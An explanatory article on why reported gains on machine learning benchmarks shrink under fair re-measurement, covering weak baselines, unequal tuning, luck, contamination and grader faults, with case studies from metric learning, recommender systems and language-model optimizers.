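# Benchmark reuse and inflated reported progress in machine learning evaluation

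## What a reported gain consists of

Machine learning programs acquire skills from examples instead of from hand-written rules. Researchers measure progress in the field with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Different models or methods attempt the same tasks, and the higher score counts as the better result. Benchmarking took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded to years of disappointed expectations by judging projects on shared data (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). Researchers now usually justify a new method by showing that it beats older ones on a well-known benchmark.

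Some of the gains reported in this way shrink or disappear when others repeat the comparison under equal conditions or on new questions. The inflation of a reported score or gain is the amount by which it exceeds what a fair measurement on new examples would give. Finding where inflation comes from requires breaking a benchmark result into its parts.

### The parts of a benchmark result

MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, shows the parts of a reported gain in simple form. It contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each labeled with the correct digit. One of its creators, Yann LeCun, kept a list of results on his personal web page. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints the list as it stood in February 1999. A plain linear classifier got 12.0% of the test digits wrong. The best entry, a combination of small neural networks,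 got 0.7% wrong.

To produce such an entry, a researcher fits a model to the training images. The researcher also chooses hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. The researcher chooses them by trying several values and comparing the results on a validation set, a group of examples held back from training. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings tried before its result goes into the paper. The test set, here the 10,000 remaining images, should not be used for training or tuning. Training also involves random choices, which depend on a number called the seed, so a second run with a different seed usually gives a slightly different score.

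The score itself is an average. If sᵢ is 1 when the model answers question i correctly and 0 when it does not, a test set of n questions gives

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

People want to know a model's expected score, which is its average over all questions of the same kind, including those nobody has written yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which the score on a test set is a good estimate of the expected score: the test questions are independent of the model, they are random draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, breaks independence. So does adaptive reuse, in which researchers choose later models based on earlier scores on the same test set. The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so a breach is a reason to suspect a score but does not prove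 it wrong.

Answers on a handwritten digit benchmark can be checked against an answer key. In newer benchmarks, a language model may have to repair software or change a customer's flight, and it is more complicated to check whether it succeeded. The grader decides whether each attempt was successful. It may be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should), a person or another model. The metric combines these verdicts into one number. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, collects the answers and scores them. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word to software testing, where a harness runs code under controlled conditions and records how it behaves.

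An agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, also needs a scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and assembles what the model reads. Some authors also call it a harness. The choice of scaffold can change a score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code.

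Researchers measure a gain against a baseline, an older or simpler method than the new one. The protocol is everything they hold fixed in the comparison: data splits, model size, tuning budget, prompts, number of runs and metric.

### From two scores to a claim

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers about evaluation, describes the steps behind a claim such as that a new method is six points better than the previous best. Researchers turn an idea for an algorithm into a trained model, measure the model on a test set and compare the result with those of existing methods. They then assume, often without argument, that the improvement will carry over to real applications.

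A reported gain is the new method's score minus a baseline's score, and the two scores may have been produced differently. The new method's score comes from its authors' own runs, after as much tuning as they chose to do. The baseline's score may come from a table in an earlier paper that used a smaller model, less tuning or another version of the metric. Differences in how the metric is computed can change a score by more than the reported gain. BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, has settings that papers often leave unstated, and Liao and colleagues report that changing them can shift a score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard of the time, first and second place were 0.14 points apart.

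### The bookkeeping

Write N for the reported score of the new method and B for that of the baseline. Write N* and B* for the scores that the two would get in a fair comparison, with one protocol, equal tuning, typical runs and new examples. The reported gain is N − B and the real gain is N* − B*. Rearranging gives

N − B = (N* − B*) + (B* − B) + (N − N*)

Here B* − B is the shortfall of the baseline, the distance between its published score and what it can do when somebody takes trouble over it. N − N* is the amount by which the new method's score is too high, and that excess has several possible sources. Splitting it up gives a fuller account:

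**reported gain = real gain + shortfall of the baseline + luck and selection + leaked questions + effects of metric and grader**

Luck and selection cover chance in which questions the test contains and in how a training run turns out, as well as the practice of reporting the best of several attempts. They also include adaptive reuse, which is selection spread over many papers. Contamination covers leaked questions. The last term covers metrics that exaggerate small differences and graders that wrongly accept or reject answers. Baselines have lucky runs and leaked questions too, so each term counts only the new method's excess over the baseline, which can be negative.

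The terms need not add exactly, because they interact. Leaking a question adds nothing to a model's score if the model would have answered it correctly anyway, so the same leak raises a better model's score less. There is also no standard correction, because the effect varies by model and task. *LeakScale* (2026) measured the effect of deliberately exposing models to test questions. On tasks in the database language SQL, the effect was more than three times larger for the model Gemma than for the model Mistral, but on Python tasks Mistral gained more.

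Suppose a paper reports 74.0 for its new method and takes the baseline score of 68.0 from an earlier publication, for a gain of 6.0 points. Another group then tunes the old method properly and it scores 72.0, so 4.0 of the 6.0 points came from poor tuning of the baseline. The 74.0 was also the best of several runs, 1.2 points above a typical one. If there were no leaks and the grading was sound, 0.8 points remain (6.0 − 4.0 − 1.2), a little over an eighth of the reported gain.

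The new method is still ahead in this example, but if the lucky run had been worth 2.5 points, the old method would lead by half a point. The calculation also assumes that 72.0 is a typical result for the baseline. If it too was the best of several runs, subtracting 1.2 points from only the new method's score understates the gain. Reported gains are often about as small as the 0.8 points here, and a test must be large enough to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the record rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points, while Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck inflates the leading score there by about 0.9 points. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) found that only 22.8% of evaluation harnesses can report the uncertainty of a score.

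### Faults inside a comparison and failure to carry over

A gain can hold up on one benchmark and still be of no use on other data. Liao and colleagues' review describes this difference with two terms from measurement theory. *Internal validity* means that the comparison holds on its own dataset and metric. The review lists differences between implementations, errors in building the test set, overfitting from repeated use of it, and inadequate baselines as threats to internal validity. *External validity* means that progress on that dataset and metric goes along with progress on related ones. As an example of where it fails, they cite chest X-rays. Pretraining on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, helps models read the X-rays, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not likely to read them better.

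Benchmarking papers from 2016 to 2021 gave readers little basis for judging external validity. In a random sample of 103, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer. Their division remains useful, though parts of the list are dated. They treated contamination mainly as duplicates between a benchmark's own training and test sets, but language models train on large parts of the web, which may include the test questions, and the evaluator usually cannot inspect the training data.

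### Four kinds of check

Several kinds of independent check exist, and each misses some components of a reported gain. Researchers name these checks inconsistently, so it is safer to describe each one plainly. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, use "replicability" when a different team writes its own code, uses other data, or does both. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS conference programme, uses the word for tests on new data and calls re-implementing a method on the old data a test of "robustness".

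Re-running the authors' code shows whether it produces the published number, and re-running it with new random seeds shows how much that number varies by chance. A result can pass both checks and still mislead, because the code repeats any flaw in the comparison. Raff and colleagues give the example of metric learning, the study of how to measure similarity between items such as images, where papers changed several components at once and so made the effect of their one new idea look too large.

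**Re-implementation under a shared protocol** means writing and tuning each method anew, with the same data, model size and tuning budget for all. This is the check that exposes a weak baseline. It takes a lot of work, and if the new results disagree with the published ones, the original authors are not necessarily at fault, because small undocumented details can matter a great deal. Liao and colleagues cite three implementations of one reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a simulated movement task, the best earned a reward of nearly 2,000, while a weaker one earned 500.

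**Re-scoring old outputs** applies a better grader or a different metric to models' stored answers, which isolates the last term of the account. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, did this for a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed a purpose-built one by 13 points in an airline customer-service test. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose agent tended to close its conversations another way, so about half of its attempts were recorded as failures without being graded. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the two agents tied.

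Xiao and Cai (2026) note in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* that stored answers can be re-scored only if the question stays the same. If the repair restores a rule that the models needed but never saw, they have to answer again. Re-scoring can also introduce errors. Liu found a re-grading command that misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error.

**Testing on fresh examples** requires new examples, collected in the same way as the old ones, that could not have influenced any earlier choice of model. A lower score on them can expose leaks and adaptive reuse, but it does not distinguish between the two, and it may only mean that the new examples are harder. Fresh examples do little to expose a weak baseline, because a badly tuned model is still badly tuned when the questions change. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test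 set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, which they attributed more to subtle differences in the new images than to years of reuse.

### Score, difference and ranking

A benchmark result can give the wrong score for a method, the wrong gap between two methods, or the wrong order, and an error in one does not imply an error in the others. The numbers in this table are invented.

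| What happened | Fair scores (new, old) | Reported scores (new, old) | Scores | Difference | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same leak helps both methods | 70, 66 | 78, 74 | 8 points too high | Right: 4 | Right |
| The old method had poor tuning | 70, 66 | 70, 61 | New one right, old one 5 too low | 9 instead of 4 | Right |
| Two close methods, small errors of chance | 70.0, 70.4 | 70.5, 70.1 | Within half a point | +0.4 instead of −0.4 | Wrong |

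In RuleArena Tax, models work out a tax bill from written instructions. The benchmark's reference answers omitted a step that turns a negative amount into zero. Xiao and Cai restored the step, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, and re-scored three language models. All three scores rose. The gap between Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B fell from 14 cases to 4, but the order did not change.

The scorer for a tax task in the LegalBench collection deleted decimal points, turning an answer of $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. It also rejected zero when that was the correct answer. Fixing both faults raised the same models' scores from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and GPT6 Luna dropped from first place to last. It had led by only one answer, and the new ranking is also weak evidence of which model is better because each model gave only one response per question.

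Rankings are often more stable than scores. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built an image dataset the same size as ImageNet but as unlike it as they could make it, then trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch with equal tuning budgets. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracy ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The best design scored about one and a half times as high as the oldest on both datasets, but the gap between them shrank from 28 percentage points to about 20, so the size of the gain depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, three language models acting as judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, but their average marks differed by a full point. Two of the judges gave marks that reached 8 for two of the nine agents' models,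 while the third gave none that high.

Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that benchmarks have contributed to science more through rankings than through scores. Hardt does not expect rankings to remain as stable for language models. A weaker model may rank higher because its training data contained more material resembling the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top.

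## Weak baselines and what careful re-implementation finds

A weak baseline usually starts when one group implements an old method badly, tries few settings for it or runs it on a weaker network. Later authors copy the low score into their own tables because re-implementing the method can take weeks. After a few years the score appears in so many papers that it looks well established, although it still comes from one set of runs.

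The best-documented case is metric learning, a branch of computer vision. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) identified the source of the low baseline results, then re-implemented the methods under the same protocol.

### The task and the old losses

A metric learning model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 128 or 512) treated as a position in space. Training should put images of the same kind close together and images of different kinds far apart. An image search engine can then return the points nearest to a query, and a face verification system can check whether two photographs are close enough to show the same person. The usual tests use classes left out of training. CUB200, for instance, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Researchers train models on 100 kinds and test them on the other 100. Precision@1 is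 the share of test images whose nearest neighbour shows the same kind of bird.

Many papers in the field propose a new loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The loss reaches zero when matching images are closer than m_pos and non-matching images are farther apart than m_neg. The triplet loss, which is equally old, requires an image to be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one by a margin m.

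Papers that proposed newer metric learning losses changed much more than the loss. With only ordinary ImageNet training and no metric learning, GoogLeNet already scores 41.1 on CUB200, ResNet50 scores 48.7 and BN-Inception scores 51.1. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and reported a large gain over methods that had used GoogLeNet. Longer embeddings also raise accuracy, and papers used different lengths. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters during training. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on CUB200, but the paper did not mention it. Most papers also had no validation set, so researchers chose settings and stopping points using test scores.

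### Where the low numbers came from

Musgrave and colleagues found that some of the scores cited for the contrastive and triplet losses seem to come from Song, Xiang and colleagues (2015), *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, which was published at a conference in 2016. The paper introduced a loss that uses the distances between images across a whole training batch, and compared it with the two older losses. The contrastive baseline split each batch of 128 images into 64 separate pairs, so it learned from less than 1% of the 8,128 possible pairs. The triplet baseline used 40 triplets from 120 images, with a margin of 1.0. Musgrave and colleagues found that the best margin tends to be around 0.1.

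Song and colleagues described this set-up openly. They argued that earlier work, which trained on separate pairs and triplets, wasted most of the information in a batch, and their comparison is reasonable evidence for that. But the contrastive loss can also use every pair in a batch, so the low score is weak evidence about the loss itself. Later authors cited it as if it were strong evidence.

*Contrastive Bayesian Analysis for Deep Metric Learning* (2022), which appeared two years after the re-implementation, still lists 26.4 for the contrastive loss and 36.1 for the triplet loss on CUB200, and credits both to the 2016 paper. Both scores come from GoogLeNet, which gets 41.1 with no metric learning. The contrastive score should have looked odd, because at face value it means that training with that loss made the network about 15 points worse. The embeddings differ in length, 128 numbers against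 512, but this explains little of the gap, since shortening them from 512 to 128 lowered the score of an untuned BN-Inception by only half a point.

A baseline this low makes large relative gains easy to reach, since any method that scores 53 has doubled it. Many papers reported gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

### The re-implementation

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, and tested one of them again with a method for picking informative pairs. Every run started from the same BN-Inception network and used the same embedding length, image cropping and batch size. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Every round used four-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the training classes into four groups and validated on each group in turn after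 training on the other three. They did not use the test classes for tuning. They then trained ten times with the best settings for each loss and averaged the results.

The table gives Precision@1 for some of the methods on CUB200, Cars196 (photographs of cars) and Stanford Online Products (SOP). Each embedding here has 512 dimensions, formed by concatenating the outputs of the four cross-validation models.

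| Method | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On CUB200 the contrastive loss had the highest score. ArcFace's 67.5 would be a 156% improvement over the old figure of 26.4, but the contrastive loss scores 0.6 points higher than ArcFace when both get the same network and tuning. On the other two datasets the best newer losses lead by 3.7 and 3.1 points. Those leads are well outside the confidence intervals, so some of the progress was real, though far smaller than the published gains.

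Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019) had reached a similar result in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*. They compared 12 methods in one implementation and found that several older ones did much better than people had believed. Most of the methods were from 2017 or earlier.

### What a flat line shows

The re-measured scores form a nearly flat line when plotted by year of publication. Because the experiment varies only the loss and holds other improvements fixed, this shows that new losses added little between 2006 and 2019, but not how much the other improvements added. Even the contrastive loss from 2006 was tested with a much newer network, newer image processing and an automated search for its settings. At an embedding length of 128 it scores 59.7, which is 33 points above the old figure, and the change from GoogLeNet to BN-Inception probably accounts for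 about ten of those points.

A shared protocol can also be unfair to particular methods. FastAP came last on CUB200 with batches of 32 images, but with batches of 256 it improved greatly and matched the other methods. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) reports a starker case from models that make predictions from linked database tables. Under its standard tuning procedure, the older method GraphSAGE improved moderately, while RelGNN lost nearly 450 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. The authors suspect that their tuning budget was too small for RelGNN's very large number of possible configurations, and they do not rule out errors in their re-implementation. A new method that does worse under a shared protocol may therefore have been run poorly by someone else, just as a weak baseline may have been.

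### Recommender systems and the missing simple methods

In research on recommender systems, authors often caused the problem by leaving strong simple methods out of their comparisons. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a neural network that picks a short list of items for a user. They counted a paper as reproducible if working code and at least one of its datasets were available, and they wrote to the authors when something was missing. Only 7 of the 18 papers met this standard.

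They then compared those seven methods, using the settings reported as best in the original papers, with much simpler ones. A typical one was the nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items that appealed to the same people as the items a user has already chosen. They searched over 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often did worse than at least one of the simple methods. On the Epinions dataset, a 2018 method called CMN placed the right item among its top five 42% of the time. Recommending the most popular items to everyone, which the original paper had not tried, did so 54% of the time.

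Another 2018 method, SpectralCF, beat the best simple method by about 50% on the training and test split published with it. The distribution of item popularity in that test set was very different from what a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made random splits, as the SpectralCF paper had described, SpectralCF did worse than recommending popular items.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, held up better. It beat the best simple method by 10% to 20% and SLIM, a linear model from 2011, by up to 5%, although its lead over SLIM disappeared on one common metric. The neural method CVAE was better than its predecessor CDL, as reported, but both lost to a simple method in most of the tests. A series of papers can therefore correctly report that each new method beats the last without improving on what existed before the series.

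Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) extended the work in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. Of 26 papers, 12 had a reproducible set-up, and older non-neural methods could beat the neural methods in 11 of those 12. Nearest-neighbour and similar methods were enough to do so in eight cases. When the comparison also included well-tuned linear models and matrix factorisation (an older technique that describes users and items by short lists of numbers), only one neural method was clearly ahead, and on only one dataset. Both studies cover only papers with usable code, so they do not show how the methods in the other papers would have done.

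The larger study also shows how a weak baseline becomes standard. Most later neural papers in the sample compared themselves with Neural Collaborative Filtering, a method from 2017, although it lost to nearest-neighbour methods on one of its two datasets and to SLIM on the other. Slow training adds to the problem. Training this method once on a popular set of film ratings took four hours, compared with four minutes for SLIM and about 12 seconds for a newer linear model that was also more accurate. Researchers who need to try dozens of settings for a slow baseline have a strong reason to borrow them from an earlier paper, even one that used different data. The re-evaluation required fitting 41,000 models and took 253 days of computing time.

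More recent studies of recommenders describe the same faults. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found no shared baseline code for any of the papers it examined. In *Eval4DiRec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise a study by Benigni and colleagues of nine recommenders that use diffusion models. Benigni and colleagues could fully reproduce only a minority of the original results, and well-tuned simpler methods often did better.

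### Seven conversational recommenders on one test

Comparisons between systems built on language models can also go wrong because a new system often runs on a larger model than the systems it is compared with. Kostric and Balog (2026) examined this in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*. ReDial contains 11,348 conversations in which one person asks for film recommendations and another gives them. At each turn, a system reads the conversation so far and ranks films. Recall@1 is the share of the human's recommendations that the system ranks first, and Recall@50 is the share it ranks in the top 50.

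Kostric and Balog began by running seven systems as their authors had. All seven came within 5% of their published Recall@50, but five differed from their published Recall@1 by more than 10%. Of those five, the early system KBRD scored higher than its paper had reported, and the other four scored lower, including ReFICR, which had the highest published score. Recall@1 also rose and fell during training, so the score depends heavily on which version of a model a researcher picks.

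They then gave all the systems the same test. Until then, each system had skipped the turns or films that its own database could not handle. MESE, for example, had covered only 78.3% of the test turns. The common test counts a film missing from a system's database as a failure. In a final version, they removed films that had already come up in the conversation, because a system can score points by repeating them.

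| System | Recall@1, published | Recall@1, common test | Recall@1, no repeats | Recall@50, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.300 |
| KGSF | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.327 |
| UniCRS | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.335 |
| ECR | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.337 |
| MESE | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.361 |
| PECRS | 0.058 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.341 |
| ReFICR | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.465 |
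| Repeating earlier films | – | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last row shows a program that only lists the films already mentioned, latest first. It beats three of the seven trained systems on the common test and reaches 88% of the best score. ReFICR scored twice as high as KBRD in the published results, but when repeats are excluded, the two score almost the same on their top recommendation. ReFICR still leads on Recall@50, 0.465 to 0.300, so its improvement over KBRD is mostly in finding suitable films rather than choosing which to put first.

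Kostric and Balog rebuilt four of the systems on each of three small language models to separate the effect of a system's design from that of its language model. Moving from a small to a medium version of GPT-2 raised Recall@1 for all four systems, by between 8% and 24%. MESE and PECRS had a higher Recall@50 than the other two with both versions of GPT-2, which suggests that their designs also contribute something. But MESE fell to last place with DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 with extra training on conversations.

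### How common the fault is

Re-running methods is too slow to cover a whole field, so *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) compares published scores with each other. Graph learning makes predictions about linked things, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite each other. A language model extracted 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. For each result, Ritzert checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset. This was true of at least one result in 67.1% of the papers.

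Ritzert's criterion for "significantly better" depended on whether the papers reported standard deviations. If both did, he applied Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain, with a 5% threshold, and assumed four runs if the number was unknown. If only one paper reported a standard deviation, he checked whether the other paper's score fell outside its 95% confidence interval. If neither paper reported one, he counted any difference as significant.

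Several of these choices raise the figure. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the average paper contributed about 31 results, so a paper counts even if only one of its many results is low. A popular baseline appears in dozens of papers, and the best of dozens of scores will be partly due to luck. The analysis also treats methods with the same basic name as the same method, and some results may come from different protocols. But the extraction missed about a third of the results in a sample that Ritzert checked by hand, so it may also have missed some better scores.

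A more cautious measure, the share of individual results with a better earlier score, was 16.8%. In 38.5% of these cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the best result on that dataset. On Peptides-struct, a dataset of molecules, a plain graph network held the record even though the paper that introduced the benchmark had given it a low score, which had made newer transformer models look like a bigger advance than they were. Weak baselines were less common on a family of datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best known score.

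Other fields show similar patterns, though the counts are not comparable. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the authors had understated how well the standard methods perform. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, studied variants of SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. In the papers that introduced them, the variants beat plain SMOTE in 79.0% of comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies find that the gains shrink when the classifier is strong and its decision threshold is well tuned. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) found that new methods for choosing input variables win less often as their authors add datasets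 and competing methods.

Tuning a good baseline is skilled work, but language models have made it much cheaper. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from deep learning papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each one they had Claude Opus 5 write a single script that could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without pretrained models. They measured how much of the published method's lead over a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the average, the script recovered:

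strength = (script − trivial) / (published − trivial)

A script's strength is the share of the published method's lead over guessing that it recovers. The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, which is equivalent to scoring 88.2 when guessing scores 50 and the published method scores 90. On 12 tasks the scripts matched or beat the published method. The scripts were not always simple, since nearly a third used a neural network library, and the task description given to the model often included the published score. On six tasks the scripts recovered less than half of the lead, and all six involved raw sequences or molecular structures instead of tables of measurements.

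## Unequal tuning in claims about language model training

Many weak baselines are scores copied from older papers, but a comparison can be unfair even when authors run the baseline themselves, with the same data and settings as their new method. Two training methods can need very different hyperparameters, so settings that suit one may hold back the other. The problem is worse for language models because training runs cost so much that few researchers can afford to tune every method they compare.

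### Why equal settings can be unfair

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch of text. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The usual choice is AdamW, which updates a parameter w at step t as follows:

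wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε) − η · λ · wₜ

Here mₜ is a running average of recent gradients, vₜ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate is η, and the weight decay λ pulls parameters toward zero.

Lion, a newer optimizer, uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Using the same weight decay for both therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage, and the conventional value of 0.1 favors AdamW.

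A single shared setting can change which method performs better. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) compares LARS, an optimizer designed for very large batches, with Nesterov momentum, a much older method. Both use a learning rate that rises gradually at the start of training, and a hyperparameter sets the shape of the rise. The table gives the median accuracy of an ImageNet classifier over 50 runs.

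| Shape of the rise | Nesterov momentum | LARS | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.79% | 75.97% | LARS, by 0.18 points |
| Quadratic | 75.92% | 75.69% | Nesterov, by 0.23 points |

When each method has the shape that suits it, the methods are 0.05 points apart. A more thorough search raised Nesterov momentum to 75.97%, the same as LARS.

Nado and colleagues also examined LAMB, a relative of LARS. Its inventors had claimed that Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, could not match it for training the language model BERT with batches above 16,384 examples. After Nado and colleagues re-tuned Adam, it scored 91.58 on a reading test with batches of 32,768, compared with LAMB's published score of 91.48. Two faults in the code had probably also held back the old Adam baseline. It lacked a standard correction for the first steps of training, and its learning rate jumped at the end of the initial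 rise. More than 3,000 copies of that code on GitHub contain the jump. Nado and colleagues did not conclude that the older optimizers were better, since more tuning would probably have improved the results of either group.

### Eleven optimizers, each tuned separately

Later papers claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues published a large test of these claims in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They define speedup by the amount of training text:

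speedup = (tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss) / (tokens the new optimizer needs)

To estimate how much data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, the researchers trained it on several amounts of data D for each model size and fitted the curve loss = α · D^(−B) + β. If a new optimizer reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and, by the curve, AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 14/10 = 1.4. This measure does not count the extra computation that some optimizers do at each step, which efficient code can keep below 10%.

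They compared AdamW with ten alternatives. Six update each parameter separately, as AdamW does. Of these, NAdamW, Mars and Cautious are meant to make the updates less noisy, Lion and Adam-mini save memory, and Sophia estimates how sharply the loss curves. The other four, Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the gradient with matrix multiplications. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 1 to 8 times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a common standard of about 20 tokens per parameter.

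The tuning had three phases:

1. Wen and colleagues tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer in six combinations of model size and data. They tried a range of values for one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went on until nothing helped. In one search for AdamW, a longer initial rise in the learning rate and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263.
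2. In six more combinations, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. AdamW had four of these, and Muon had only the learning rate.
3. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have cost too much. They fitted a formula to the best values from the 12 smaller combinations and used it to predict good settings. For AdamW they also ran one full search at this size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

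| Comparison | Speedup |
|---|---|
| New optimizers over AdamW, as most of their papers claimed | 1.4 to 2 |
| AdamW with a tuned learning rate over AdamW with a common recipe | up to 2 |
| Best new optimizers over tuned AdamW, 130 million parameters | about 1.4 |
| The same, 300 and 520 million parameters | about 1.3 |
| The same, 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1 |

The common recipe for AdamW comes from the 2020 GPT-3 paper, and its learning rate is much too low for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues list seven papers that used this recipe, including one by Wen. Tuning the learning rate alone can speed up AdamW by as much as was claimed for many new optimizers, so a weak baseline could account for an entire reported gain.

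All four matrix-based optimizers still beat AdamW after equal tuning in models of up to 520 million parameters, but most of the claimed differences were too large. The inventors of Soap had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claim of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Tuning the baseline does not always make a comparison fair. The Sophia paper tuned the learning rate for AdamW, but its software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with properly shuffled text. In a later test, Sophia had no significant speedup over AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

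At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup did not lead to better benchmark scores. With 8 times the standard data, the average over ten benchmarks was 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though a model that size would be nearly six times as large as any tested. Moonshot trained its much larger Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at that scale but not how long AdamW would have taken.

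### Comparing before training ends

Some papers compare optimizers partway through training. This can give the wrong ranking because some settings make the loss fall quickly at first and then level off. The learning rate also normally falls toward zero late in a run, and the loss then drops by different amounts for different optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves can cross several times during this phase, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

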